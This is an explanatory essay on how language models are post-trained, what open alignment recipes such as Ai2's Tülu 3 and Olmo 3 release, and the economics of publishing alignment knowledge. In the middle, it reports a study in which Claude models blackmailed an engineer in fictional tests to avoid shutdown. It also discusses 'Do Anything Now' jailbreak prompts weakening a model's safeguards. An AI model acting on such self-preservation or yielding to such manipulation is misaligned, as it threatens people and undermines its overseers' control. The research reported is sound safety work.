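# Public-interest research institutions and open alignment knowledge

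## How language models are aligned, and who does the work

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from February 2026, describes it as steering advanced systems "to reliably act as we intend them to, without unintentional or harmful behaviours". For language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, most alignment happens during training. Developers have a growing number of alignment techniques, training methods that make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or admit what it does not know.

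The companies with the strongest models do not publish full details of this training. One proposed remedy is the public-interest lab, a nonprofit, university or government body whose purpose is to produce knowledge for everyone to use. Such a lab can publish an open recipe, meaning the data, code, settings, intermediate models and evaluations that an outside team needs to repeat the training. Whether these labs can keep alignment techniques publicly available depends partly on how the techniques work and who else is developing them.

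### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model learns in two phases. In pre-training, it processes text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and says that labs collect and filter 10 to 20 times as much as they use. Nathan Lambert, who built open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) until 2026, is one of the best-informed writers on this subject and also an advocate of openness.

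Pre-training produces a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on later training, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes prompting the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made by training that base model further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

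Post-training is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. It relies on three main methods.

Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to imitate the responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but developers leave the instruction out of the scoring so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step in its 2022 InstructGPT models. Lambert now considers about a million prompts a good number, and other AI models write most of the responses.

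Preference training starts from comparisons. A person, or increasingly another AI model, looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. They then adjust the language model to maximize

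$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term measures how far the model π has drifted from its starting version π_ref, and β sets how heavily the formula penalizes that drift. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained hard enough to raise its score will produce high-scoring answers that read badly. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs of answers.

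Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks with a checkable result. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, a program checks the answer or runs the tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Ai2 named the method with Tülu 3 in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous two months later with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

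In 2022 developers finished a model in a short sequence of steps, but the process has since become much more elaborate. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast episode from mid-2026, Lambert and his former Ai2 colleague Timbers describe a new pattern in which a company first trains separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields. It then trains one general model to match each specialist in its field. DeepSeek's V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten specialist models as teachers.

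Researchers disagree about how much post-training contributes. *LIMA*, an influential 2023 paper, argued that a model learns nearly everything in pre-training and that alignment mostly teaches it a format. If so, a few thousand good examples would be enough, and almost any lab could afford it. Lambert thinks the paper drew the wrong lesson. He points out that Ai2 raised the average benchmark score of one small model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48 by changing little besides the post-training. Post-training is also using more compute. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialized chip running for an hour) on the reinforcement learning for R1, roughly 5% of what it had used to pre-train the underlying model. Lambert writes that by 2026 a single experiment on how reinforcement learning scales could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

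### Why the same training makes a model safer and more useful

The case for treating safety and usefulness together goes back to InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A base model that ignores a request and one that produces abuse both do so because they continue text in ways that resemble their training data. Training a model to follow instructions helpfully and safely should therefore help with both problems.

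The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors to write and compare answers, and used their work to train versions of GPT-3, the company's main model at the time. The training largely worked. People preferred the largest of the new models, called InstructGPT, to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful language. Measures of social bias did not improve significantly. Performance on some standard language tests dropped, which the team called an "alignment tax" and largely fixed by mixing pre-training text back into the training. Ouyang and colleagues said that they had aligned the model with the preferences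 of a particular group, mainly their contractors and themselves.

Language models now act on their own with software tools, which creates more serious problems for developers than toxic sentences. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why some of Anthropic's Claude models would blackmail an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. They attributed this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and so taught the models little about how to behave when using tools.

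Training the model on examples of good conduct in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples, about 85 million tokens, brought it to about 1%. The team then matched that result with 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These experiments varied the training data but used supervised fine-tuning throughout, the same method that teaches a model to answer a question about a president.

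The two aims can still conflict. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, and when Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. But much of alignment also improves the product, which gives a company reason both to pay for it and to keep the results from its competitors.

### The institutions

Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models of its time. It sells access to Claude but does not release its weights. It publishes some of its alignment research, and *Teaching Claude Why* describes in some detail how the team built its training data, but the paper's account of one technique is far from enough to reproduce the model.

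DeepSeek is one of the companies that release open weights, which means anyone can download and run the finished model. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes this from a fully open release, which also includes the training data and code. DeepSeek also writes unusually informative technical reports, and Lambert regards the one on R1 as the clearest public account of how to post-train a reasoning model. An outsider can learn a lot from such a report and still be unable to repeat the work. James Landay, a director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes open weights more bluntly in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026): "That's open distribution." Some releases fall between open weights and fully open. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

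Ai2 is the leading example of a nonprofit lab that releases everything. Tülu 3 and the Olmo 3 models of 2025 are among its best-known recipes, though it lost both Lambert and Timbers in 2026. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists research that depended on this openness. For example, Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate models to show that paraphrased test questions in the data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. The final model's weights alone would not have been enough for that study. Ai2 compiled the list itself, and most of its examples concern understanding models, with little about new ways to align them. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 began another round of releases with Olmicro, five small models for studying how abilities develop during training. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for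 the largest Tülu 3 model.

University groups usually have even less computing power, and they contribute ideas. Researchers at Stanford introduced DPO in May 2023. According to Lambert, no notable model used it for several months, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). Zephyr-Beta, from the company Hugging Face, and Ai2's Tülu 2 then showed that it could work well, and DPO became the standard preference method in open work through 2024. Lambert worked on both models. Landay wants universities to build leading-edge systems as well, arguing that they can plan beyond a product cycle and pursue questions that earn no revenue.

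Governments have mostly set up institutes to test models and fund research. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its Alignment Project has awarded about £27 million to some 60 projects in eight countries. The institute gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant in *The Alignment Project*. Some of the money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are also among the backers. The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer, but the project has since said on its website that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely.

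### Why agriculture is the comparison

Public-interest AI labs are too young to have much of a record, so crop research is the best candidate for evidence about how they might fare. The United States began funding a national system of agricultural experiment stations in 1887, and foundations later helped create the international crop centers behind the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s onward. A private seed industry grew up alongside this public work, sometimes building on it and sometimes competing with it. Economists have been measuring the results since the 1950s, including the returns on the research and how companies responded. A new wheat variety, like a training recipe, takes years of skilled work to develop and very little to copy. But a good variety can stay in use for a decade or more, while a post-training recipe can look dated within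 a year. Crop research also carries less risk of misuse, since a better wheat variety is of little help to someone planning an attack.

### The case for public-interest labs in six premises

The argument for funding such labs to develop and publish alignment techniques needs each of these claims to be at least mostly true.

1. Firms undersupply alignment knowledge and disclose too little of what they have. A company that discovers how to make models more honest pays the full cost of the discovery, while much of the benefit would go to other companies' users if it published. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in a UK government press release. Spending too little and saying too little are separate failings, and a firm might be guilty of only one.

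2. Alignment knowledge is leaving public view. This is a claim about a trend, so it takes more than pointing to today's secrets. Lambert and Timbers see a fork between the simple recipes of fully open labs and what frontier companies now do. Yet Lambert also recalls earlier periods when open recipes fell behind and then recovered, and several Chinese companies still describe their methods in detail.

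3. Labs with small budgets can find things that matter for the strongest models. DPO is an encouraging precedent, at least for open models. On the other side is Lambert's own remark that the three-stage recipe behind Olmo 3 does not represent what frontier labs are doing. If findings from small models do not carry over, a public lab could end up keeping an excellent record of how to align systems that hardly anyone uses.

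4. Public money adds to private research rather than replacing it. Economists call the good outcome complementarity and the bad one crowding out. Suppose a grant pays for a study that a company would otherwise have carried out: the world learns nothing extra, although more people may get to read the result.

5. The institutions can last, and their output can stay public. A lab needs money and experienced people for longer than one grant or one donor's enthusiasm. Its published work faces a different danger, because a company can build on a free recipe and close off the improved version. Old files remain available to anyone who downloaded them, but in a field that moves this fast they lose value unless someone keeps them up to date.

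6. Openness does more good than harm. A complete recipe lets outsiders check a developer's safety claims and build on the method. It also shows anyone who wants a model without safeguards which data to leave out and which training steps to reverse. The balance may well come out differently for a set of preference data than for a collection of dangerous prompts, in which case the useful question is what to publish and when.

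## What an open recipe contains

The case for public-interest labs depends on what they publish. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's paper on its second generation of open models, describes released weights as only the last product of a long recipe. A recipe that another team can repeat has seven parts: a base model, the training data, the code, the settings, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the evaluations, and a record of what failed.

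Ai2's Tülu 3, from November 2024, is far behind current models but is still a good example of an open recipe. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) documents nearly everything the team did to turn a base model into an assistant. At the time, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, had publicly available post-training data.

### What each part is for

Post-training has to start from a base model. Ai2 used Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B). If a company releases only its finished chat model, outsiders can train it further, but they cannot separate their own alignment work from the company's earlier work. Nvidia's 70B Nemotron model of 2024, for example, started from Meta's chat model. Alibaba withheld the 32B base model of its Qwen3 family, probably for competitive reasons, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*.

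Without the data, outsiders cannot trace a behavior to the training examples that produced it or check whether test questions leaked into training. The Tülu team found leaks in several popular public datasets. It treated a test question as leaked if more than half its tokens fell within eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training example. Cleaning one mathematics dataset removed 11.3% of it. The team could not check rival models this way because their makers had not released the training data.

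Code specifies details that a paper leaves vague. Early in the project, models trained with Ai2's software performed differently from models trained elsewhere on the same data. The team traced most of the gap to a widely used library. When that library split a batch of examples into smaller pieces, it gave equal weight to each example rather than each token, so a ten-word answer counted as much as a thousand-word one. The phrase "we minimized the average error" would accurately describe either method.

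Settings can matter more than the choice of method. In one set of trials, the team started with a model that averaged 55.7 across its benchmarks and applied the same form of preference training to the same data, varying the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and one other setting. The resulting averages ranged from 46.8, which is worse than with no preference training, to 57.3. Even a careful paper can be ambiguous about settings. *Tülu 3* gives the drift penalty for the final 70B reinforcement learning run as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. Changing only the random seed also moved the 70B model's average after supervised fine-tuning between 70.0 and 72.6, so a team that followed the recipe perfectly could still miss the published score by two points.

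Intermediate checkpoints let researchers see which training stage changed a behavior without paying to repeat earlier stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how assistants respond to different varieties of a language, used checkpoints from before and after preference training for ten models. Research of this kind currently depends heavily on the nonprofit Ai2, which had released nine of the ten models. Hugging Face had released the other.

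Outsiders need the evaluation code because two teams can score the same model differently. On MATH, a set of competition problems, changing how the software extracted the final answer could raise a score by up to 10 points. Ai2 also set some tests aside until its models were finished. IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. Ai2's 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval but 24.3 on a held-out test with a similar design and different instructions. Meta's 8B chat model fell almost as far, from 80.6 to 26.1.

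Publishing failed experiments saves others the money they would spend repeating them. The team tried online DPO, in which the model learns from fresh comparisons of its own answers, and found little or no gain on grade-school mathematics and a loss on competition problems. Synthetic preference data for mathematics and coding did not improve either skill. With a fixed set of 64,000 prompts, using 383,000 answer pairs worked about as well as using 64,000.

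### Tülu 3 from start to finish

The team began by collecting 23.3 million prompts, but 22 million of them came from a single mathematics dataset, and the team used few of those. Other prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, from volunteers and from paid experts. To fill gaps, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent problems. It kept them varied by having GPT-4o write from the points of view of about 250,000 fictional people, such as a machine learning researcher.

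For supervised fine-tuning, the team chose 939,344 prompts and trained on them twice. It generally kept answers written by people or leading models. GPT-4o wrote new answers where they were missing or came from a weaker model.

The next stage was preference training. For each prompt, the team sampled answers from four models, which for some prompts included its own partly trained model. GPT-4o then graded every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team took the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those that scored lower. This gave 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. In a smaller trial, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B worked nearly as well as GPT-4o as the judge, with the resulting models scoring 57.2 and 57.3 on average.

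The team trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the preferred answer and y_r the rejected one. Each fraction compares how likely the model in training, π_θ, is to write an answer with how likely its starting version, π_ref, was to write it. The loss falls when training raises the likelihood of the preferred answer by more than that of the rejected one. The function σ turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss is large when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. β controls how strongly a given change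 in likelihood affects the loss. The original DPO formula does not include the answer lengths |y_c| and |y_r|. Dividing by them counteracts the tendency of both people and AI judges to favor longer answers.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\left[v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)\right],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

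This is the RLHF formula with a checking program v in place of the reward model. A correct answer earned α = 10 points and a wrong one earned none. As in RLHF, the second term penalized drift from the starting model. The stage used only 29,946 prompts: 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, 7,500 competition problems, and 14,973 instructions that a program could check.

| After this stage | Training examples (8B) | Average, 8B | Average, 70B | Safety, 8B | Safety, 70B |
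|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 939,344 | 60.6 | 72.6 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Preference training | 271,409 | 64.7 | 76.2 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Verifiable rewards | 29,946 | 65.1 | 76.2 | 85.5 | 88.3 |

Preference training added about four points to each average, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. The gains from reinforcement learning came in the subjects it targeted. The 8B model went from 84.3 to 87.6 on grade-school mathematics, and the 405B model went from 59.9 to 67.3 on competition problems after only 75 training steps, when the team ran out of computing power. A team that judged the recipe by its average scores in 2024 might well have dropped reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek's R1 soon made central to the field.

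The finished models beat Meta's chat versions of Llama 3.1 on the benchmarks that guided development, by 65.1 to 62.9 at 8B and 76.2 to 74.1 at 70B. Meta's models scored higher on the tests Ai2 had kept aside, by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B and 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B. The reversal is hard to interpret because Meta may have used some of those tests in development, but an outsider who saw only the first comparison would have had no reason to suspect a reversal.

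Repeating the final training takes fairly little compute. The published times add up to just under 900 GPU-hours for the 8B model and around 7,300 for the 70B model, excluding earlier experiments. People seem to reuse parts of the recipe more often than they repeat it at full size. In July 2026, Ai2's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, showed about 22,900 recent downloads of the supervised mixture and 81 of the 70B preference data.

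### Opening the earlier stages

Tülu 3 is an open recipe for post-training only. Meta did not release the training data for Llama 3.1, the base model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a behavior of the finished model came from Ai2's training or was already in the base. Ai2 removed that obstacle in November 2025 by releasing Olmo 3. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced the release of the whole "model flow", which covers every stage from raw text to finished assistant, with tools for tracing a model's output back to its training data.

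Pre-training now has several stages. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the 7B model first processed 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Mid-training then added roughly 100 billion tokens with more science, mathematics and code, and a shorter stage taught the model to handle long documents. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during mid-training, then fell to 54.4 after the long-document stage. A team that starts from someone else's finished base model doesn't see these changes, and could easily credit its own post-training with abilities that mid-training made possible.

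Ai2 had been releasing this kind of material since its first open model. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, the training logs and tools for finding which text the model saw at each step. Researchers have used such releases, though often for questions far from alignment. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) followed Olmo 3 through about 40 checkpoints across all three stages. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compared a model's internal activity during training with recordings from human brains. The team chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints.

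A complete recipe can still be too expensive to repeat. For Olmo 3.1, an update in December 2025, Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning on the 32B reasoning model for 21 days on 224 GPUs, VentureBeat reported. This took about 113,000 GPU-hours, some 130 times as many as the final training of the 8B Tülu 3 model. The extra training improved scores by more than 20 points on one test of instruction-following and by about 4 to 5 points on several others. Most university groups could not repeat the run to check the result, though they could study it.

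Ai2 says in *Introducing Olmicro* that researchers had asked for models they could study on modest hardware. Olmicro partly meets that need with five models, which start at 275 million parameters and come with 1,707 checkpoints. Pre-training the smallest takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine, and the largest takes about a week on 16 of them. A trend line through the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, which suggests that small experiments can forecast the results of larger ones, at least over this range and for this kind of score.

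The release also makes it easier to change one stage and keep the rest. *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, explains that Ai2 lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of each stage and started the next from the weights alone. Researchers can therefore start from any pre-training checkpoint and try a different mid-training mix. This makes the release an excellent starting point for alignment research, but it covers only base models and leaves out post-training, the part of the recipe that matters most for that research. Ai2 reports promising post-training experiments, including a score of 77.3% for the largest model on a mathematics test, but did not publish the post-trained models or the code that produced them.

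DR Tulu 2, which Ai2 released a day later, does cover post-training and adds a training environment, which Tülu 3 did not need. It is a 4B research agent, a model that searches for sources, reads them and writes up an answer. Most such agents practice on the live web through paid search services, so anyone repeating the training later would have to pay the fees and would find different pages. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* explains that the team collected web pages in advance and built simulated search environments from them. Search fees for a training run fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average wait for results during an attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. Ai2 has released the weights, method and training software along with the environments, without which a recipe for a model that acts through tools would be incomplete.

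This kind of openness takes planning. The model card for the first DR Tulu, rl-research's *DR Tulu 8B*, includes an apology that some checkpoints are missing because the team no longer has them.

### Degrees of openness

DeepSeek's R1 came with weights and a detailed report but no training data. Outsiders can try the reported method on their own data, but they cannot check whether test questions leaked into R1's training data or find the examples that led it to refuse a particular request. If they copy the method successfully, they will know that it works but not whether the report describes everything DeepSeek did.

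Nvidia's recent Nemotron models come closer, with much of their data public. A good dataset is useful to build on even if others are missing, but a partial release is less helpful for explaining the model. If a behavior has no visible source in the published data, it could come from the unpublished data or from an interaction between the two. Retraining on only the published data would produce a different model.

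Anthropic has published a statement of aims for its model, which neither company's release provides. Its constitution, a new version of which came out in January 2026, explains how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, and is used in training. Another lab could write its own training examples from the constitution, but would not learn from it how Anthropic turns the text into training data, how much of that data it uses, or at which stage. Outsiders also can't test which passages made a difference, because Claude's weights and data are private. R1 and the constitution therefore have almost opposite gaps, so placing them on a single scale from closed to open makes little sense. For alignment in particular, a statement of aims arguably belongs in the recipe too. Without one, outsiders can measure what a model does but can't tell whether its developers wanted that.

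Complete releases are rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. However, in the report's introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

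The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved license. A permissive license on the weights is not enough to make a model open-source AI, because the OSI's definition also covers data and code. The European Open Source AI Index is more detailed. It scores the base model's data and weights separately from those of later training, and it also scores training code, several kinds of documentation, and licenses. It has no entry for intermediate checkpoints or failed experiments, two of the things that made Tülu 3 useful to other researchers.

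### How much of the recipe is alignment

All of Tülu 3 counts as alignment under a broad definition. A narrower definition has to be based on the training data, because the same training methods can teach safety or mathematics.

By that measure, Tülu 3 is mostly about capability. Mathematics accounts for 334,252 of the 939,344 supervised prompts, or 36%, and coding for another 15%. Three safety datasets contribute 110,983 prompts, just under 12%. The rest covers general conversation, factual knowledge, other languages and following precise instructions, where helping the user and behaving as intended are hard to tell apart. The reinforcement learning stage had no safety prompts.

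The safety data teaches a model which requests to refuse and which to answer. Two of the three datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, supplied 50,000 prompts each. They include direct requests for harmful help, attempts to trick the model, and harmless requests. The third, CoCoNot, has 10,983 prompts covering a wider range of situations, including questions that lack necessary information or treat the model as a person. It also contains acceptable requests that resemble bad ones, which Lambert and colleagues found useful for preventing needless refusals.

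When the team left the three safety datasets out of the 8B model's supervised fine-tuning, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while every other score moved by less than two points. A public lab could therefore improve or replace the safety data without redoing the rest of the recipe, but someone else could also omit it with little effect on the model's other scores.

The 8B model's safety score fell in the later stages of training, to 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, even as its overall average rose. The largest drop, from 88.3 to 62.0, was on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are designed to talk a model out of its rules. Some of the lost caution may have been excessive, since the model got slightly better at a test that includes harmless questions with alarming words, but that cannot account for most of a 26-point fall in resistance to manipulation.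 The grading likely contributed, because the preference prompts included safety questions but GPT-4o gave no separate grade for avoiding harm. If a lab released only its final model, users would see a respectable score of 85.5 without learning that it had fallen during training.

The score deserves some skepticism because Ai2 set tests aside for every skill except safety. Two of the six safety tests also came from the same projects as the training data, although the team removed overlapping prompts. The recipe includes a way to check whether progress in mathematics carries over to unfamiliar problems, but no equivalent check for safety.

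Tülu 3 also depended on closed models. The team judged the existing WildGuardMix answers too weak and had GPT-4o write replacements, so Tülu 3 learned partly by imitating OpenAI's decisions about what to refuse and how. Ai2 could publish those answers, but it had no access to the training that had taught GPT-4o to give them. An open recipe can therefore include the results of a private alignment technique without disclosing the technique itself.

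Open recipes barely cover character training, which aims to give a model consistent traits and values across many situations. Tülu 3's target skills include knowledge, mathematics, general chat and safety, but not character. Its data can teach a model to decline a dangerous request without teaching it to be candid about its own mistakes or to accept correction. Ai2's two newest releases add little on character, since Olmicro stops before post-training and DR Tulu 2 is trained to do better research.

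Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. The advice data in Anthropic's blackmail experiments was only 3 million tokens, and supervised training of the 8B Tülu 3 model on its full, much larger data mixture took 192 GPU-hours. A small lab could run many attempts at that scale. It would also need people who know what good examples look like, and tests that can distinguish a model with good values from one that has learned to sound as if it has them.

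## Alignment knowledge as a public good

The first premise in the case for public-interest labs is that companies spend too little on alignment and disclose too little of what they find. Economists have made the same two complaints about research in general since around 1960. Their arguments depend on who can use a piece of knowledge and whether anyone can prevent that use.

### Four kinds of goods

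A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if its owner can easily keep people from using it. A loaf of bread is both, which makes it a private good. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A lighthouse guides every passing ship, including those whose owners paid nothing, and a second ship doesn't dim the light for the first. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, is excludable but not rival. A commons, such as an ocean fishery, is rival but not excludable.

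| | Owner can exclude others | Nobody can easily exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: a skilled post-training team | Commons: a public benchmark |
| **Use leaves as much as before** | Club good: a secret recipe | Public good: a published recipe |

Tülu 3 is a public good because Ai2 can't recall downloaded copies and one more download takes nothing from anyone. A company's secret training recipe would be just as easy to copy if outsiders had access, but secrecy makes it a club good, usually with the company as its only member. A post-training team is a private good because the time an engineer spends on one model can't be spent on another, and the employer decides which model the engineer works on.

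In the strict sense, a commons is a shared resource that can be used up, though people often apply the word to anything freely shared, including open-source software. A recipe isn't a commons in the strict sense, because copying it doesn't use it up. A public benchmark comes closer, because each developer that tunes its models to the test questions makes the scores less informative for everyone else.

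A published recipe is still not a perfect public good, because readers need more than the text to use it, including tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents don't fully record. The economist Richard Nelson, revisiting his own early work in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), writes that in established technologies, much of the understanding behind good practice comes from practitioners' experience of what works and what sometimes goes wrong. Post-training is a young field, but it already has plenty of tacit knowledge. For example, DPO was public for months before developers found the learning rate that made it work well.

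Readers also need compute to use a published recipe. Anyone may repeat the training behind Olmo 3.1, but few university groups can afford to. Some of the recipe's benefits therefore go only to organizations with money and experienced staff. This means that a company gives away less than it seems to when it publishes a recipe, and that a public lab can't expect people to use its recipes just because they are online.

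### Why companies spend too little

Arrow (1962) observes in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that passing on information often costs close to nothing. If an extra user costs nothing, charging for information turns away somebody who would have benefited, so information that already exists should be free. But a firm that gives its findings away earns nothing from them. Patents and secrecy restore some of the reward by restricting use, so the more they benefit the inventor, the less everyone else can use the knowledge.

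Suppose a new alignment technique costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five labs. Its total value is 20, twice its cost, but a lab that pays for it alone loses 6. If the five labs split the bill, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead. But each would do even better by letting the other four pay, since it would then get 4 for nothing. If enough labs reason this way, nobody develops the technique.

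The developer might try to recover its costs by selling the technique to the other four labs for, say, 3 each. Arrow gives two reasons why a market like this works badly. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. The first buyer can also pass it on at almost no cost, which undercuts the seller. Legal protection only partly helps, because using information tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

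Risk makes the problem worse. A firm can't buy insurance against failed research, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. Arrow notes that a large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, so this probably applies less to today's frontier labs than to a startup.

He expects the shortfall to be largest in basic research, which is used mainly for further research. Its value is hard to predict, and it may earn its owner money only if other firms can't use it. For alignment, this suggests that companies will pay more readily for a dataset that fixes next month's model than for research into why training sometimes fails to carry over to new situations.

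A single dominant lab would not necessarily spend more on alignment research, even though it would collect more of the benefits itself. In Arrow's comparison of market structures, a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If a major cost-saving invention would raise a monopolist's profit from 20 to 100, the monopolist gains only 80, because it was already earning 20. The outside inventor could collect the full 100. Arrow concedes that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of an invention, but that advantage would have to outweigh the weaker motive for the monopolist to spend more.

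Nelson had made a similar case for public support of basic research in 1959. He had also argued that universities and public labs are generally better places for it than company labs, because they are more used to making findings fully public. In 2006, he thought he had been wrong to picture basic research as work done with little interest in its uses. At Bell Laboratories, for example, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and Shockley found new physics in trying to explain why. Anthropic's blackmail experiments similarly began with misbehavior in the company's own models and led to a more general finding about what training teaches. Firms will fund some research of this kind because they have a direct use for it.

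The result of the five-lab example also depends on its numbers. If the technique were worth 12 to one lab, that lab would pay the full 10 itself. InstructGPT was probably such a case, since people much preferred the trained models to GPT-3. The theory therefore gives reason to expect a shortage mainly of alignment research whose benefits are spread across many labs or depend on further research that someone else may do.

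A shortage of research also does not prove that public money will fix it. Arrow wanted governments and other bodies outside the profit system to finance research, but he also cited his RAND Corporation colleague Charles Hitch, who argued that governments avoid risky projects and centralize too much. Arrow suggested setting budgets by the returns on past research, and called an early estimate of the returns on hybrid corn research encouraging. Nelson came to think that explaining public research only by market failure was "at best incomplete", because it left out how universities and scientific communities work.

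### When a lab shares what it already has

Disclosure is a separate decision, because by then the lab has already spent the money. Suppose one of the five labs has the technique and would gain 3 by keeping it secret, perhaps from customers who prefer its better-behaved models. If it shared the technique, its four competitors would become safer, and it would gain some amount s from each of them. It shares only if

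$$4s > 3$$

which means that s has to be more than 0.75.

A lab can benefit from a competitor's safety because a serious failure at one company could bring regulation or public distrust on all of them. In the worst cases, the failure could directly harm anyone, including people at other labs.

The lab's calculation leaves out what the technique is worth to its competitors. Each would gain 4 from it, or 16 together, while the lab would give up only 3 by publishing. If s is 0.5, the lab gets back only 2, so it still keeps the technique secret. Competitors might also ignore what it publishes. If only two of the four would adopt the technique, s has to exceed 1.5 for the lab to gain by publishing.

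For most commercial know-how, s is about zero. A carmaker gains nothing when a competitor learns to build cheaper engines. Safety knowledge is unusual, so a company might reasonably publish a way to stop its model from blackmailing people while keeping secret how it trains the model to write code. Some safety work also gives competitors little help with anything else. Removing the safety data from Tülu 3's supervised training barely changed the 8B model's other scores, so sharing such data would make a competitor's model safer without making it much more capable.

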